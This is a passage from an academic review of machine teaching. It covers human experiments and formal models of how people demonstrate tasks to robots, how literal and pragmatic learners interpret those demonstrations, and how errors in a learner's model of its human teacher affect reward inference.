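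In the second study, 108 people saw five demonstrations per game. The order of difficulty made no difference overall. On the hardest tests, people who had seen only difficult demonstrations got 46 per cent right, compared with 34 per cent for those who had progressed from easy to difficult. People also did better on these tests when the maps had little clutter and each resembled the one before it (45 per cent) than when the maps were cluttered and dissimilar (31 per cent).

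The participants' comments suggest why SCOT did so poorly. Some said they worked out what each tile was worth, as an IRL learner would, but others said they had memorised the robot's moves. For someone who memorises moves, a demonstration on the boundary between two choices is just another path to remember. Even those who reasoned about rewards may have needed repetition, which SCOT removes as redundant.

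These demonstrations were all chosen in advance. Lee and colleagues later added the tests and follow-up demonstrations from the delivery example, and a model of the person's beliefs that the robot can revise. The model is a large collection of particles, each a possible set of reward weights. When the robot demonstrates a detour around mud, particles consistent with the detour keep their relative probabilities, and the others become less likely the more strongly they conflict with it. A wrong answer on a test updates the particles in the same way, but favours those consistent with the mistaken belief.

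Particles let the robot account for people who forget or misunderstand things. An exact IRL model rules out every reward function that conflicts with a demonstration, so it can't explain a person who sees the detour and then predicts that the robot will drive straight through the mud. With particles, the robot can conclude that the lesson didn't work, and it starts again with a fresh set of particles if the person's answers conflict too strongly with its model. It also uses the particles to predict which path the person would expect on each new map, so that it can demonstrate a different one.

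In a user study, this closed-loop teaching reduced the regret of people's test answers by 43 per cent compared with a baseline. Some of the improvement may come from the tests themselves, since being tested helps people learn even if the teacher doesn't use the answers. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* builds on a simpler version of the loop, in which a person who answers wrongly sees the correct path beside their own, but the robot doesn't choose a new demonstration to address the mistake. Comparing the two versions with the same people and maps would help separate the effect of feedback from that of adapting the demonstrations.

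## How people teach by demonstration

Human teachers rarely know a learner's update rule, and many have never thought about how a machine learns. Ho and colleagues ran two online experiments to test whether people nevertheless perform a task differently when someone will learn from watching them. They recruited 60 people for each experiment and split them between a group that only did the task and a group that showed it to a partner.

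### Showing compared with doing

In the first experiment, people moved around a grid with three possible goals and knew which one carried the reward. To reach a goal up and to the right, they could go up first or right first, but going right first would also make sense for someone heading for the lower right corner. Over two goals of this kind, the showing group took the clearer path an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the doing group (p < 0.001). The instruction to show accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation between people.

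For the third goal, in the lower right corner, the model predicted no difference between the groups. But people in the showing group swerved on the way there more often, on an average of 0.83 trials compared with 0.26 in the other group (p = 0.03). Ho and colleagues suggest that the swerve may draw attention to a final, direct approach. They tested for this pattern only after noticing it in the paths, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

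The second experiment used a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or had a penalty of 2 points, which makes eight possible reward functions. Everyone first practised finding out which colours were dangerous and using that knowledge on a new grid, so they had some experience as learners. The groups then completed one round for each reward function.

| Average per person | Doing | Showing |
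|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first such visit | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

Entropy is zero when someone enters tiles of only one colour and rises as visits spread more evenly over the colours. The clearest difference, in the last row, is that people who were showing often went back and forth between safe tiles, as the model predicts for a teacher who cares only about the learner's beliefs. The two groups earned about the same reward (p = 0.80).

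Ho and colleagues then gave the recorded paths to a standard IRL algorithm, which is a literal learner. The algorithm inferred a reward function closer to the true one when it learned from the showing group's paths. However, they had restricted it to zero or negative rewards for every tile except the goal. Without that restriction, it might have inferred from someone's loops over orange tiles that orange had a positive reward.

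### A partner they never saw

The showing group taught an imagined learner and never found out what their partner had concluded. Everyone received the bonus they would have earned if the partner had done as well as possible. The experiments are therefore evidence only about open-loop teaching.

Demonstrating also cost participants little. Moves had no penalty, so looping between safe tiles took only time, and stepping on a dangerous tile cost 4 cents. With eight possible reward functions on a small grid, people could easily see what needed explaining. Someone teaching a robot to tidy a kitchen has much more to convey and less idea of what the robot already knows. Ho and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their 2018 model, which assumes that the teacher knows exactly how the learner's beliefs will change.

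### Planning for what the learner will think

People might also take roundabout paths because being watched makes them more erratic. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Communication in Action* by fitting two models to each person in the colour experiment. In one model, the person planned only for reward, with an adjustable amount of randomness. In the other, the person also valued raising a literal learner's belief in the true reward function.

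The second model has three more adjustable numbers, so its fit should improve by about 3 on the likelihood-ratio statistic even if the extra numbers capture nothing real. The average improvement was 3.5 in the doing group and 13.5 in the showing group, so randomness alone doesn't explain the showing group's behaviour. The improvement varied a lot between people (standard deviation 8.8), so some probably planned for their partner much more than others.

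In a new experiment, showing meant giving up more points. Eighty people crossed a grid to a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point for each step and 10 for landing on a red tile. Green "jumper" tiles could carry them over the next tile. These worked three times in four in rounds where they were strong, and one time in four in rounds where they were weak. The showing group also won or lost 50 points depending on whether a partner could tell if the jumpers were strong or weak. They were teaching a fact about the environment instead of a reward function, but the problem of choosing an informative path is the same.

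One way to teach that the jumpers are strong is to jump repeatedly where it is safe, so that the learner can count the successes. Another is to jump towards a red tile. Someone who tries this presumably expects to clear it, so even a failed attempt suggests that the jumpers are strong. The second method only works if the learner reasons about why the teacher jumped. Ho and colleagues simulated a teacher that assumed the learner only counted outcomes, and it jumped more often than someone just doing the task but didn't take more risks.

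People in the showing group made 0.71 more jumps per round than the doing group, and the odds that a jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high (p < 0.0001 for both). With strong jumpers, a risky jump lands on red a quarter of the time, so its expected loss is 2.5 points. People were thus willing to accept a small expected loss to influence a conclusion worth much more. This is the best evidence in these studies that human teachers consider how a learner interprets intentions, though they still had to imagine the learner.

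### Telling the learner that it is being taught

In 2018, Ho and colleagues studied how observers interpret demonstrations. They had four new people watch each of the 464 demonstrations from the colour experiment, half of which came from the showing group. Two of the four read that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them which colours were safe. The other two did not read this. All four then judged whether each colour was safe or dangerous and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

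| | Odds of a correct answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration came from the showing group | multiplied by 1.5 | 3.3 points higher |
| Learner read that it was meant to teach | multiplied by 1.14 | 3.6 points higher |

These are odds ratios, so the gains in accuracy are smaller than they may appear. A learner who would otherwise answer 75 per cent of the questions correctly would answer about 82 per cent correctly after a showing demonstration and about 77 per cent after reading the message. The message raised confidence as much as a better demonstration did but improved accuracy much less.

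The message was false for half the demonstrations, since people in the doing group weren't trying to show anyone anything. A pragmatic learner should benefit most when someone is teaching, but the study found no significant interaction between the message and the type of demonstration. The message also mentioned the question learners would have to answer, so it may have helped by telling them what to look for.

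The jumper experiment had a similar second stage, in which 320 people each watched all 16 rounds by one teacher. Demonstrations from the showing group more than doubled the odds of a correct answer, but telling people that the teacher meant to inform them had no significant effect (p = 0.90). Ho and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations left little to interpret, because each jumper was either strong or weak and the answer was already fairly clear.

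Interpretation can matter more when a demonstration is ambiguous. Ho and colleagues discuss an experiment by Butler and Markman (2012), in which a researcher who was tidying up put an unfamiliar block on some paperclips, which stuck to it. The children then received similar blocks that weren't magnetic. Four-year-olds tried harder to pick up paperclips with these blocks if the researcher had first said "Look, watch this" than if he had placed the block deliberately without addressing the children, or had seemed to drop it. Three-year-olds showed no such difference. Putting the block on the paperclips didn't help with tidying up, so a child who took it as a demonstration had more reason to think it showed something about blocks of that kind.

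### Choosing what to demonstrate

Willing teachers don't necessarily choose good examples. In Cakmak and Lopes's study, 80 people chose the starting points of the optimal paths they showed a robot. The four tasks involved either two kinds of terrain or two possible destinations. In the second task, crossing dark ground used ten times as much battery as crossing light ground.

Half the participants read only that they should choose the most informative paths. The others also received advice based on the teaching algorithm. According to this advice, a good path shows the robot every kind of terrain and what to choose when several options are reasonable, while a path whose alternatives are obviously bad reveals little. Cakmak and Lopes measured the share of possible reward weights that a learner using inverse reinforcement learning would still consider after the demonstrations.

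| Task | Chose an optimal set, without advice | Chose an optimal set, with advice | Share left, without advice | Share left, with advice | Share left, best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.027 |

Five people in 40 found an optimal set of demonstrations without advice, compared with 17 who had it (p < 0.01). The reduction in the learner's uncertainty was statistically significant only in the second task (p < 0.05), which isn't surprising with ten people in each group. The advice helped least in the first task, where both kinds of terrain used the same amount of battery.

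Even with advice, most people chose badly by this standard. Some assumed that the longest path would be the most informative. Others started very close to the goal, tried to include obstacles, or stopped after too few demonstrations. The five who succeeded without advice don't seem to have succeeded by luck, because their explanations made sense. One, for example, had tried to include as many crossroads as possible.

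The participants knew nothing about how the robot learned. The study shows that people's ordinary idea of a good example doesn't match what inverse reinforcement learning needs, and that a few sentences can reduce the mismatch.

### Showing or telling

It isn't obvious why people who can talk would teach by demonstration. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) compared demonstration with verbal teaching when the teacher and learner saw different things. The learner had eight seconds per round to steer a robot and collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles added points, squares subtracted them and triangles were worth nothing. The colour of a circle or square determined how many points it added or subtracted. The learner saw only shapes and colours. The teacher saw the values, and half the teachers also saw the learner's display.

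The experiment had ten rounds and included 164 pairs and 111 people who played alone. After each round, the teacher either sent chat messages or replayed the same level while the learner watched.

| Condition | Mean final score |
|---|---|
| Alone, seeing the values | 168 |
| Demonstration, teacher sees shapes and colours | 98 |
| Demonstration, teacher doesn't see them | 105 |
| Chat, teacher sees shapes and colours | 100 |
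| Chat, teacher doesn't see them | 59 |
| Alone, seeing only shapes and colours | 59 |

Demonstration and chat worked about equally well when the teacher saw what the learner saw. When the teacher didn't, chat fell by about 0.9 standard deviations, to no better than having no teacher, but demonstration was unaffected. Teachers who shared the learner's view wrote about pink circles, while the others had to refer to positions or to what the learner had just done, such as the first object it had picked up. Shape words made up 11.1 per cent of the first group's vocabulary and 0.2 per cent of the second's.

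The chat teachers adjusted to what they knew about the learner, but the demonstrators showed little sign of doing so. Most demonstrators just played as well as they could. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of people who played alone with the values visible, or with whether they could see the learner's display. This may be why demonstration was so robust. Someone who plays the level well doesn't need to know what the learner can see, because the learner watches the path on their own display and works out the reasons for it.

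Playing well also left out some useful information. If a teacher collects three circles and scores 18, for example, the learner can't tell that two were worth 8 each and the third only 2. The teacher could have collected a single circle to reveal its value, without penalty, because scores during demonstrations didn't count. Sumers and colleagues looked for strategies like this in the rounds where teachers played suboptimally and found no clear pattern. Learners who watched demonstrations better understood the general rule that circles are good, but only those who chatted with a fully informed teacher gave enough weight to the most valuable combination of shape and colour.

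These teachers had better opportunities to adapt than those in Ho and colleagues' colour experiment, because they watched a real learner after every demonstration. Yet they seem to have adapted less. They had only eight seconds to act and a more complicated rule to convey, and the learner could see their scores, which may have encouraged them to try for high ones. The two studies differ in too many ways to say which of these factors mattered. The comparison is also based mainly on scores, so it could miss subtler teaching, such as collecting the best object first. Still, it suggests that a learner shouldn't assume that everyone asked to teach will depart from optimal behaviour.

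Sumers and colleagues propose demonstrating the general behaviour first, then using language to correct specific mistakes. They didn't test this combination.

### Training people to give better evidence

Cakmak and Lopes's advice changed which examples people chose. We can also try to change how people express their preferences to match what the learner assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with choices between two options rather than demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a program infers a reward function from many such choices, which requires an assumption about how people make them.

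Participants learned the rewards in a delivery game and then compared pairs of short paths. One could assume that people prefer the path that collects more reward, or that they prefer the path with better decisions, meaning those that give up less of the reward still available. These assumptions can predict different choices because a poor decision, such as buying a lottery ticket, can still turn out well.

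Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people towards one assumption or the other. They displayed the relevant number beside each path, taught people to calculate it, or reworded the question. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?", and in the other versions they asked which path had better immediate outcomes or which reflected better decision-making.

| Method | People per group | Shift towards collected reward | Shift towards good decisions |
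|---|---|---|---|
| Display the figure | 39 to 43 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 |
| Train in the same game | 10 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 |
| Train in one game, test in another | 10 | p < 0.01 | none |
| Reword the question | 9 | p < 0.05 | small, not significant |

Displaying the figure is only a proof of concept, because it requires the reward function that the program is trying to infer. The other methods are practical, but the evidence for them comes from very small groups. The tests also compared individual answers, and each person gave about 50, so a few unusual participants could have strongly influenced the results.

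The third row is relevant to Chan and colleagues' suggestion that people could learn to demonstrate short-sightedly. Such training is useful only if people can apply it to tasks where nobody knows the reward function. Here the simple rule carried over to a new game, but the harder one didn't. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating the quality of decisions tired people out, and participants who had learned the harder rule did report more difficulty concentrating. People's untrained answers were also fairly close to the harder rule already, which left less room for improvement.

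When people's answers followed the assumed rule more closely, the program usually inferred a better reward function. But people who had learned to compare collected reward in the original game followed the rule closely, and the program still learned worse from their answers than from those of untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to an identifiability problem, in which several reward functions can fit answers that follow the rule perfectly. Human teachers may therefore provide too little information even when they behave exactly as the learner expects.

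The experimenters had given everyone the reward function, so they could check that the new wording changed how people expressed that function and not what they wanted. This check isn't possible when people express their own preferences. People may also adjust their answers without prompting. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train a learning system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to instil norms they wanted it to have. Such answers show how people want the system to behave, which may differ from what they would choose for themselves.

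## What happens when the learner misjudges the teacher

Sumers and colleagues' demonstrators mostly just played well, while many people in Ho and colleagues' colour experiment made an extra effort to teach. A learner that meets a new person doesn't know which kind of teacher it has. A literal learner with a pedagogic teacher draws conclusions that are too weak, while a pragmatic learner with a fixed demonstrator draws conclusions that are too strong, because it treats accidental details as deliberate. Milli and Dragan prove that, under fairly general assumptions, the pragmatic learner's mistake is at least as bad as the literal learner's.

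### A ranking of four pairs

Let U(teacher, learner) be the average payoff that a pair earns. The ranking is

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(fixed, literal) ≥ U(fixed, pragmatic),

and the proof has one line for each inequality:

1. The pragmatic learner is the best response to the pedagogic teacher, so no other learner earns more with that teacher.
2. The pedagogic teacher does at least as well with the literal learner as the fixed demonstrator does.
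3. The literal learner is the best response to the fixed demonstrator, so no other learner earns more with that demonstrator.

The proof assumes that both players have the same payoff, which can be the total reward or the accuracy of the learner's inference. The measure has to stay the same throughout, because a change that improves one can worsen the other. For example, in the paperclips and staples game, the best teacher at θ = 0.49 raises the total reward by leaving the learner with a false belief.

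The learner must also respond as well as possible to the teacher it expects, and learners trained by trial and error may not. In Caselles-Dupré and colleagues' experiment with robot arms, the pragmatic learner did better than the literal one even with an ordinary teacher, which couldn't happen if the literal learner were responding as well as possible to that teacher. The top of the ranking held in another of their test environments, where the pedagogic teacher and pragmatic learner were the best pair and the learner mastered every goal in half the time the ordinary pair needed.

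The teacher only has to improve on the fixed demonstrator, so the proof holds even for a teacher who makes many mistakes. But the usual formula for a pedagogic teacher doesn't guarantee an improvement. Suppose there are two equally likely reward functions and three possible demonstrations. Under the first reward function, a fixed demonstrator gives demonstration A 90 per cent of the time and B and C 5 per cent each. Under the second, it gives A 10 per cent of the time and B and C 45 per cent each. A literal learner that guesses the more likely reward function is right 90 per cent of the time. A pedagogic teacher with α = 1 gives A only 82 per cent of the time under the first reward function, because B and C also get some of the probability, and the learner's overall accuracy falls to 88 per cent.

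Milli and Dragan point out that the same proof works at any depth of reasoning. If a learner can't tell which of two consecutive rounds of reasoning its teacher has reached, overestimating the teacher is at least as bad as underestimating them.

### Which learner to choose

We can check the ranking on the grass and pavement example. After seeing someone on the pavement, the literal learner gives a probability of 1/3 that walking on the grass is allowed, and the pragmatic learner gives 1/5, as calculated earlier for α = 1. After seeing someone walk on the grass, both are certain that it is allowed. The score is the average log probability the learner gives to the truth, so scores closer to zero are better.

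With a pedagogic teacher and a pragmatic learner, if grass is allowed, the teacher takes it three times in four and the learner scores log 1 = 0. Otherwise the learner scores log(1/5) = −1.61, so its average when grass is allowed is −1.61/4 = −0.40. If grass is forbidden, the learner always scores log(4/5) = −0.22. The average over the two cases is (−0.40 − 0.22)/2 = −0.31.

| Teacher | Learner | Mean log score |
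|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | −0.31 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | −0.34 |
| Fixed | Literal | −0.48 |
| Fixed | Pragmatic | −0.51 |

The order is as predicted. The literal learner's score also depends less on who is teaching, differing by 0.14 between the two teachers, compared with 0.20 for the pragmatic learner.

However, a designer can't use the ranking to choose a learner, because it compares two mistakes that happen with different teachers, and the learner has to work with whatever mixture of teachers turns up. On the grass, the pragmatic learner gains 0.027 with a pedagogic teacher and loses 0.037 with a fixed demonstrator. It is therefore the better choice if more than about 57 per cent of teachers are pedagogic.

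The choice may also make no difference. If the learner only has to answer "allowed" or "forbidden", both learners say "forbidden" after the pavement demonstration, because the probabilities they assign to "allowed", 1/3 and 1/5, are both below 1/2. They are right equally often, seven times in eight with a pedagogic teacher and three times in four with a fixed demonstrator.

### People who were trying to teach

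Milli and Dragan then tested the ranking by running both learners on the recorded paths of the doing and showing groups in Ho and colleagues' colour experiment. Each learner began with equal probabilities for the eight reward functions and guessed whichever ended up most probable. The pragmatic learner assumed that the teacher followed Ho and colleagues' 2018 model, with the settings that had best fit these demonstrations.

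As the theory predicts, the pragmatic learner was significantly less accurate with the doing group than the literal learner was with the showing group. The literal learner also did slightly better than the pragmatic learner with the showing group. That difference wasn't significant, so it doesn't establish that literal learners are better with people who are trying to teach. It is still surprising, because the pragmatic learner was clearly ahead when Milli and Dragan used simulated pedagogic teachers instead of people, and because its model had been adjusted to the people it was learning from.

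One possible explanation is that some people in the showing group weren't really teaching. The fixed-demonstrator model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of the doing group, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of the showing group. The showing group had about 30 people, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a half to five sixths. When Milli and Dragan simulated a showing group in which 70 per cent were pedagogic and the rest were fixed demonstrators, the pragmatic learner's accuracy dropped by about ten percentage points to 90 per cent, while the literal learner's accuracy hardly changed.

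They also tried a model in which each person switches between the two ways of acting from move to move. The best single setting for the whole group had people acting pedagogically half the time. Even a mix of 1 per cent one behaviour and 99 per cent the other fitted far better than either pure model. This is probably because a pure model gives some moves almost no probability, and one such move can ruin its fit to a whole path. Mixing in a little of the other model prevents that, so the better fit is only weak evidence that people switch.

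Differences between people reduced the pragmatic learner's accuracy more than it fell when each person switched between teaching and not teaching. The learner was right 97 per cent of the time when everyone acted pedagogically half the time, but 90 per cent when each simulated person's rate of teaching was fitted to a real participant. The fitted rates tended to cluster near always and never. The learner gets almost no deliberate moves to learn from when a person hardly ever teaches, though it still gets some from a person who switches often.

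Mixed teachers explain only part of the result. At 90 per cent, the pragmatic learner would still have beaten the literal one, but with real people it didn't. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the pedagogic model in ways nobody has identified, and that the literal learner copes better with these departures. Their evidence comes from one small grid with eight reward functions, and from people who never saw the learner they were teaching.

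### Options the teacher never considered

A pragmatic learner relies heavily on what the teacher could have done but didn't, so it may be wrong whenever the teacher overlooked an option. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, and who never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A learner that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

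The same thing could happen on the grass. Suppose the walker doesn't notice a way across and takes the pavement whatever the rule is. The walk then provides no information about the rule, and a learner that ignored it would keep its belief at 1/2 and score −0.69. The literal learner scores −0.75 and the pragmatic learner −0.92. Both assume the walker chose not to cross the grass, but the pragmatic learner treats that choice as stronger evidence.

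Freedman and colleagues simulated people who chose the best demonstration from a list of options, and learners that were wrong about which options were on it. When the best option was on both the person's list and the learner's assumed list, leaving out options and adding extra ones had opposite effects, which cancelled out on average. The worst results came when each list had options missing from the other and only the learner's list had the best one. The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, but in this case a few very bad outcomes made the average high. In a separate example, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, so they demonstrated a long one that crossed lava. The learner assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava and had rejected it.

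A literal learner can also infer the wrong preferences, since all these learners used the Boltzmann model. Chan and colleagues found that wrongly assuming a Boltzmann teacher harmed inference much more than differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one of their examples, a person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see far enough ahead to notice a better one, and the learner concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the better one. Milli and Dragan's ranking covers only mistakes about whether someone is teaching, and a literal learner can make many others.

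### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pragmatic learner's guesses about the reward function by giving it the more accurate model in which people switch between teaching and doing. This model predicted the showing group's moves much better, but the learner's guesses were no more accurate.

They explain that predicting behaviour and inferring rewards are different tasks. A model's predictive likelihood is the probability it gives to the observed behaviour when the reward function is known. Its inferential likelihood is the probability that a learner using the model would give to the true reward functions after seeing the behaviour. They illustrate the difference with nine observations of three kinds of behaviour, here called X, Y and Z.

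| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times observed under reward function 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Times observed under reward function 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models, reward function 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| First model, reward function 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second model, reward function 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first model gives the nine observations a probability of (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, or about 0.0033. The second gives them (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵, or about 0.0008, so the observed behaviour is four times as probable under the first model.

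For the inference, the learner starts by considering the two reward functions equally likely. X and Z identify the reward function with certainty under either model, so only the three observations of Y matter. After seeing Y, a learner with the first model gives each reward function a probability of 1/2, and its inferential likelihood is (1/2)³ = 1/8. A learner with the second model gives the first reward function 1/3 and the second 2/3. Since one Y came from the first reward function and two came from the second, its inferential likelihood is (1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148, which is higher than 1/8. (Milli and Dragan print the exponent as 3 instead of 2. That would give about 0.099 and contradict their claim, but the correct figure supports it.)

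The example is weaker than it looks. The first model matches the observed frequencies exactly and does worse only because the learner's prior is wrong. The second reward function produced six of the nine observations, but the learner considered it no more likely than the first, and the second model's mistake happens to compensate for this. If the learner instead starts with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, the first model scores 4/27 (about 0.148) and the second scores 16/125 (0.128), so the better predictor is also better for inference.

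One model of people's behaviour can predict it better than another and still lead to worse inferences about what they want. Suppose people pause before setting off 90 per cent of the time, whatever their reward function, and then go left 60 per cent of the time under one reward function and 40 per cent under the other. Model A has the right figure for pausing but puts the chance of going left at 50 per cent under both. Model B has the right figures for going left but puts the chance of pausing at 50 per cent. Model A predicts behaviour better because pausing is so regular, but a learner that uses it can't learn anything about the reward function. A learner that uses model B will draw correct inferences, because these depend on how behaviour differs between reward functions, and model B is right about that.

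Even a small error in the learner's model of the teacher can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that when actions can vary continuously, for any set of demonstrations there is a possible teacher who differs from the learner's model by an arbitrarily small amount, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs this teacher by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions the learner saw. A real person is unlikely to differ from the model in such a contrived way.

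The encouraging result is

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average model error.

The model error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's real action probabilities and the assumed ones, which is zero when they match. c measures how strongly the log-probability of an action curves as the reward parameters change. The bound requires the log-probability to have a single peak and bend downwards everywhere, for both the real teacher and the model. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further mustn't make them more likely to choose vanilla again. Hong and colleagues show that even simple navigation tasks can violate this condition. But they found that small model errors didn't cause large reward errors in grid tasks or in the video game Lunar Lander, including with human players.

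This is compatible with Milli and Dragan's claim. A better model lowers the limit on the error, but the error can still rise while staying below it. Hong and colleagues' examples are short-sighted people and people with false beliefs about how the environment works. Pedagogic teachers may not satisfy the condition, since their choices depend both on the rewards and on which alternatives the learner might confuse with the truth.

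### Who controls the outcome

Lazarski and Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that average performance isn't the only consideration. They say that a pragmatic learner responds more to what the person does, whether or not its model of the person is accurate, and so leaves the person more control over the outcome. We can test this on their building task, in which the teacher and then the learner each place one more block to complete a low or a tall shape. In our test, the learner starts with a probability of 0.2 for the low shape, and neither player makes errors.

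| Teacher | Learner | Payoff if the goal is low | Payoff if the goal is tall | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Fixed | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Fixed | Pragmatic | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The averages follow the ranking, with the literal learner earning 1.6 and the pragmatic learner 1.2 when the demonstrator is fixed. A fixed demonstrator who wants the tall shape considers the side and the top equally good places to start, so they put the first block at the side half the time. The pragmatic learner mistakes this for a request for the low shape.

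But the literal learner gets its 1.6 by building the tall shape every time. Even after a side block, it assigns the low shape a probability of only 1/3, so no action by the teacher can get it to build the low shape. This is the incorrigible learner described earlier. A teacher can get the pragmatic learner to build either shape by choosing the right block.

The two learners behave differently only when the learner's initial probability for the low shape is below 1/3. Above that, the literal learner also answers a side block with another side block. The literal learner therefore has an advantage with fixed demonstrators exactly when nobody can redirect it. The rarer the low shape is, the larger the share of teachers who must be pedagogic before the pragmatic learner earns more on average. That share is 50 per cent when the probability of the low shape is 0.2, and 98 per cent when it is 0.01.

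Making the rarer goal more important wouldn't by itself favour the pragmatic learner. If every payoff for the low shape were more than twice as large, a literal learner that knew this would also answer a side block with another side block, because a one-in-three chance of a much larger payoff would be worth taking. A best response already accounts for the stakes and the probabilities, provided the learner has them right.

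The case for control is much stronger when the learner may have the wrong prior. Suppose the learner still assumes a probability of 0.2, but people actually want the low shape 60 per cent of the time. With fixed demonstrators, the literal learner earns 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 on average, while the pragmatic learner earns 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The pragmatic learner earns more whenever the true frequency is above 1/3. Milli and Dragan's third inequality doesn't rule this out, because a learner with the wrong prior no longer gives the best response.

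The example has two weaknesses as an argument for pragmatic learners. First, the pragmatic learner puts its block at the side whatever the teacher does, so a learner that always used the side without reasoning would give people just as much control. Second, the pragmatic learner has to expect a nearly faultless teacher, as we saw when discussing how the side block becomes conclusive. If it allows for errors more realistically, it may stick with the tall shape too. The claim that the learner's responsiveness doesn't depend on an accurate model therefore needs qualifying, because its responsiveness does depend on which model it has.

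Control also doesn't help people who don't know how to use it. Someone who wants the tall shape has to realise that a side block will be misunderstood. Lazarski and Fisac proved that a pragmatic learner can make every goal reachable in some games where a literal learner can't, but they didn't test whether people find the right actions. Milli and Dragan showed that one well-regarded model of teaching gave a pragmatic learner no measurable benefit with real people. They measured how often the learner was right, but didn't examine whether a person who noticed a mistake could have corrected it.

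### Inferring how someone teaches

A learner doesn't have to decide in advance what kind of teacher it has. It can keep a probability for every combination of reward function and teaching strategy, and update them all together. If φ is the strategy, Bayes' rule becomes

P(R, φ | s, a) ∝ P(a | s, R, φ) P(R, φ).

In the grass example, a learner that considers a pedagogic teacher and a fixed demonstrator equally likely predicts that someone will take the pavement with probability 3/8 when grass is allowed. After seeing someone take the pavement, the learner believes grass is allowed with probability 3/11, or about 0.27, which is between the literal and pragmatic learners' probabilities.

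Finding out which strategy someone uses can take much longer than finding out whether grass is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both kinds of walker stay on the pavement, so the learner can never tell them apart. If the learner already knows that grass is allowed, seeing someone walk on it on three walks out of four raises its belief that they are pedagogic only from 50 to 63 per cent. After fifteen walks out of twenty, it is 93 per cent sure. Because it has long known about the grass by then, knowing the strategy helps only if the same person goes on to teach something else.

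Losey and O'Malley tested this approach in simulation. In their screw-sorting example, a learner that inferred both the cutoff and each person's strategy for choosing screws made fewer sorting errors than one that assumed everyone used the same strategy. It caught up with a fully informed learner even when it started with the wrong idea of how common each strategy was. A learner that averaged over the strategies without updating their probabilities did not catch up, and could do worse than one that assumed the more common strategy.

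The next experiment used inverse reinforcement learning on 8 × 8 grids. Each simulated person had a strategy between −1 and 1, where negative numbers meant favouring neighbouring tiles with low rewards and positive numbers meant favouring those with high rewards. The experiment simulated 100 people for each combination of three noise levels and three feature counts (4, 8 or 16). In all nine combinations, joint inference lost significantly less reward than assuming that everyone's strategy was −1 or that everyone's was +1.

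However, the comparison didn't include a learner that assumed a strategy of 0, which is the standard Boltzmann model and the obvious guess when strategies are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The learner also saw an action for each of the 64 tiles, far more than a single path would reveal. All the simulated people were fixed demonstrators, because their strategies don't depend on the learner's beliefs. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a learner can recognise a pedagogic teacher.

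Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, come closer to that question. Their learner asks about one option at a time, as a film service might ask whether you liked a film, and the teacher answers yes or no. A naive teacher answers truthfully, while a planning teacher may say yes to a mediocre film if that will lead the learner to ask about similar but better ones.

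A learner that is certain its teacher plans faultlessly can tell from one answer which of two unrelated films the teacher prefers, because such a teacher would say yes only to the better one. A naive teacher who likes both films might truthfully say yes to the worse one, and the learner would then get their preference backwards. Peltola and colleagues therefore give the learner a model that combines both kinds of teacher, and the learner infers the weight of each from the answers. They found that expecting a planning teacher and getting a naive one was very harmful, and that the combined model protected against this. People in their user study also earned more with the combined model than with a learner that assumed they were naive.

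This seems to conflict with Milli and Dragan's finding that a mixed model didn't help. In their introduction, they say they tested estimating how pedagogic each person is, but the result they report uses a single weight for everyone. Their simulations suggest that the pragmatic learner does worse because people differ, and a shared weight can't capture those differences. Inferring each person's strategy might therefore still help. The two studies also used different kinds of evidence. A yes or no leaves little room for unexpected behaviour, while a path across a grid can depart from both models. Joint inference can only choose among the strategies on its list, so it offers little protection if people use a different one.

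### Literal learners that are easy to teach

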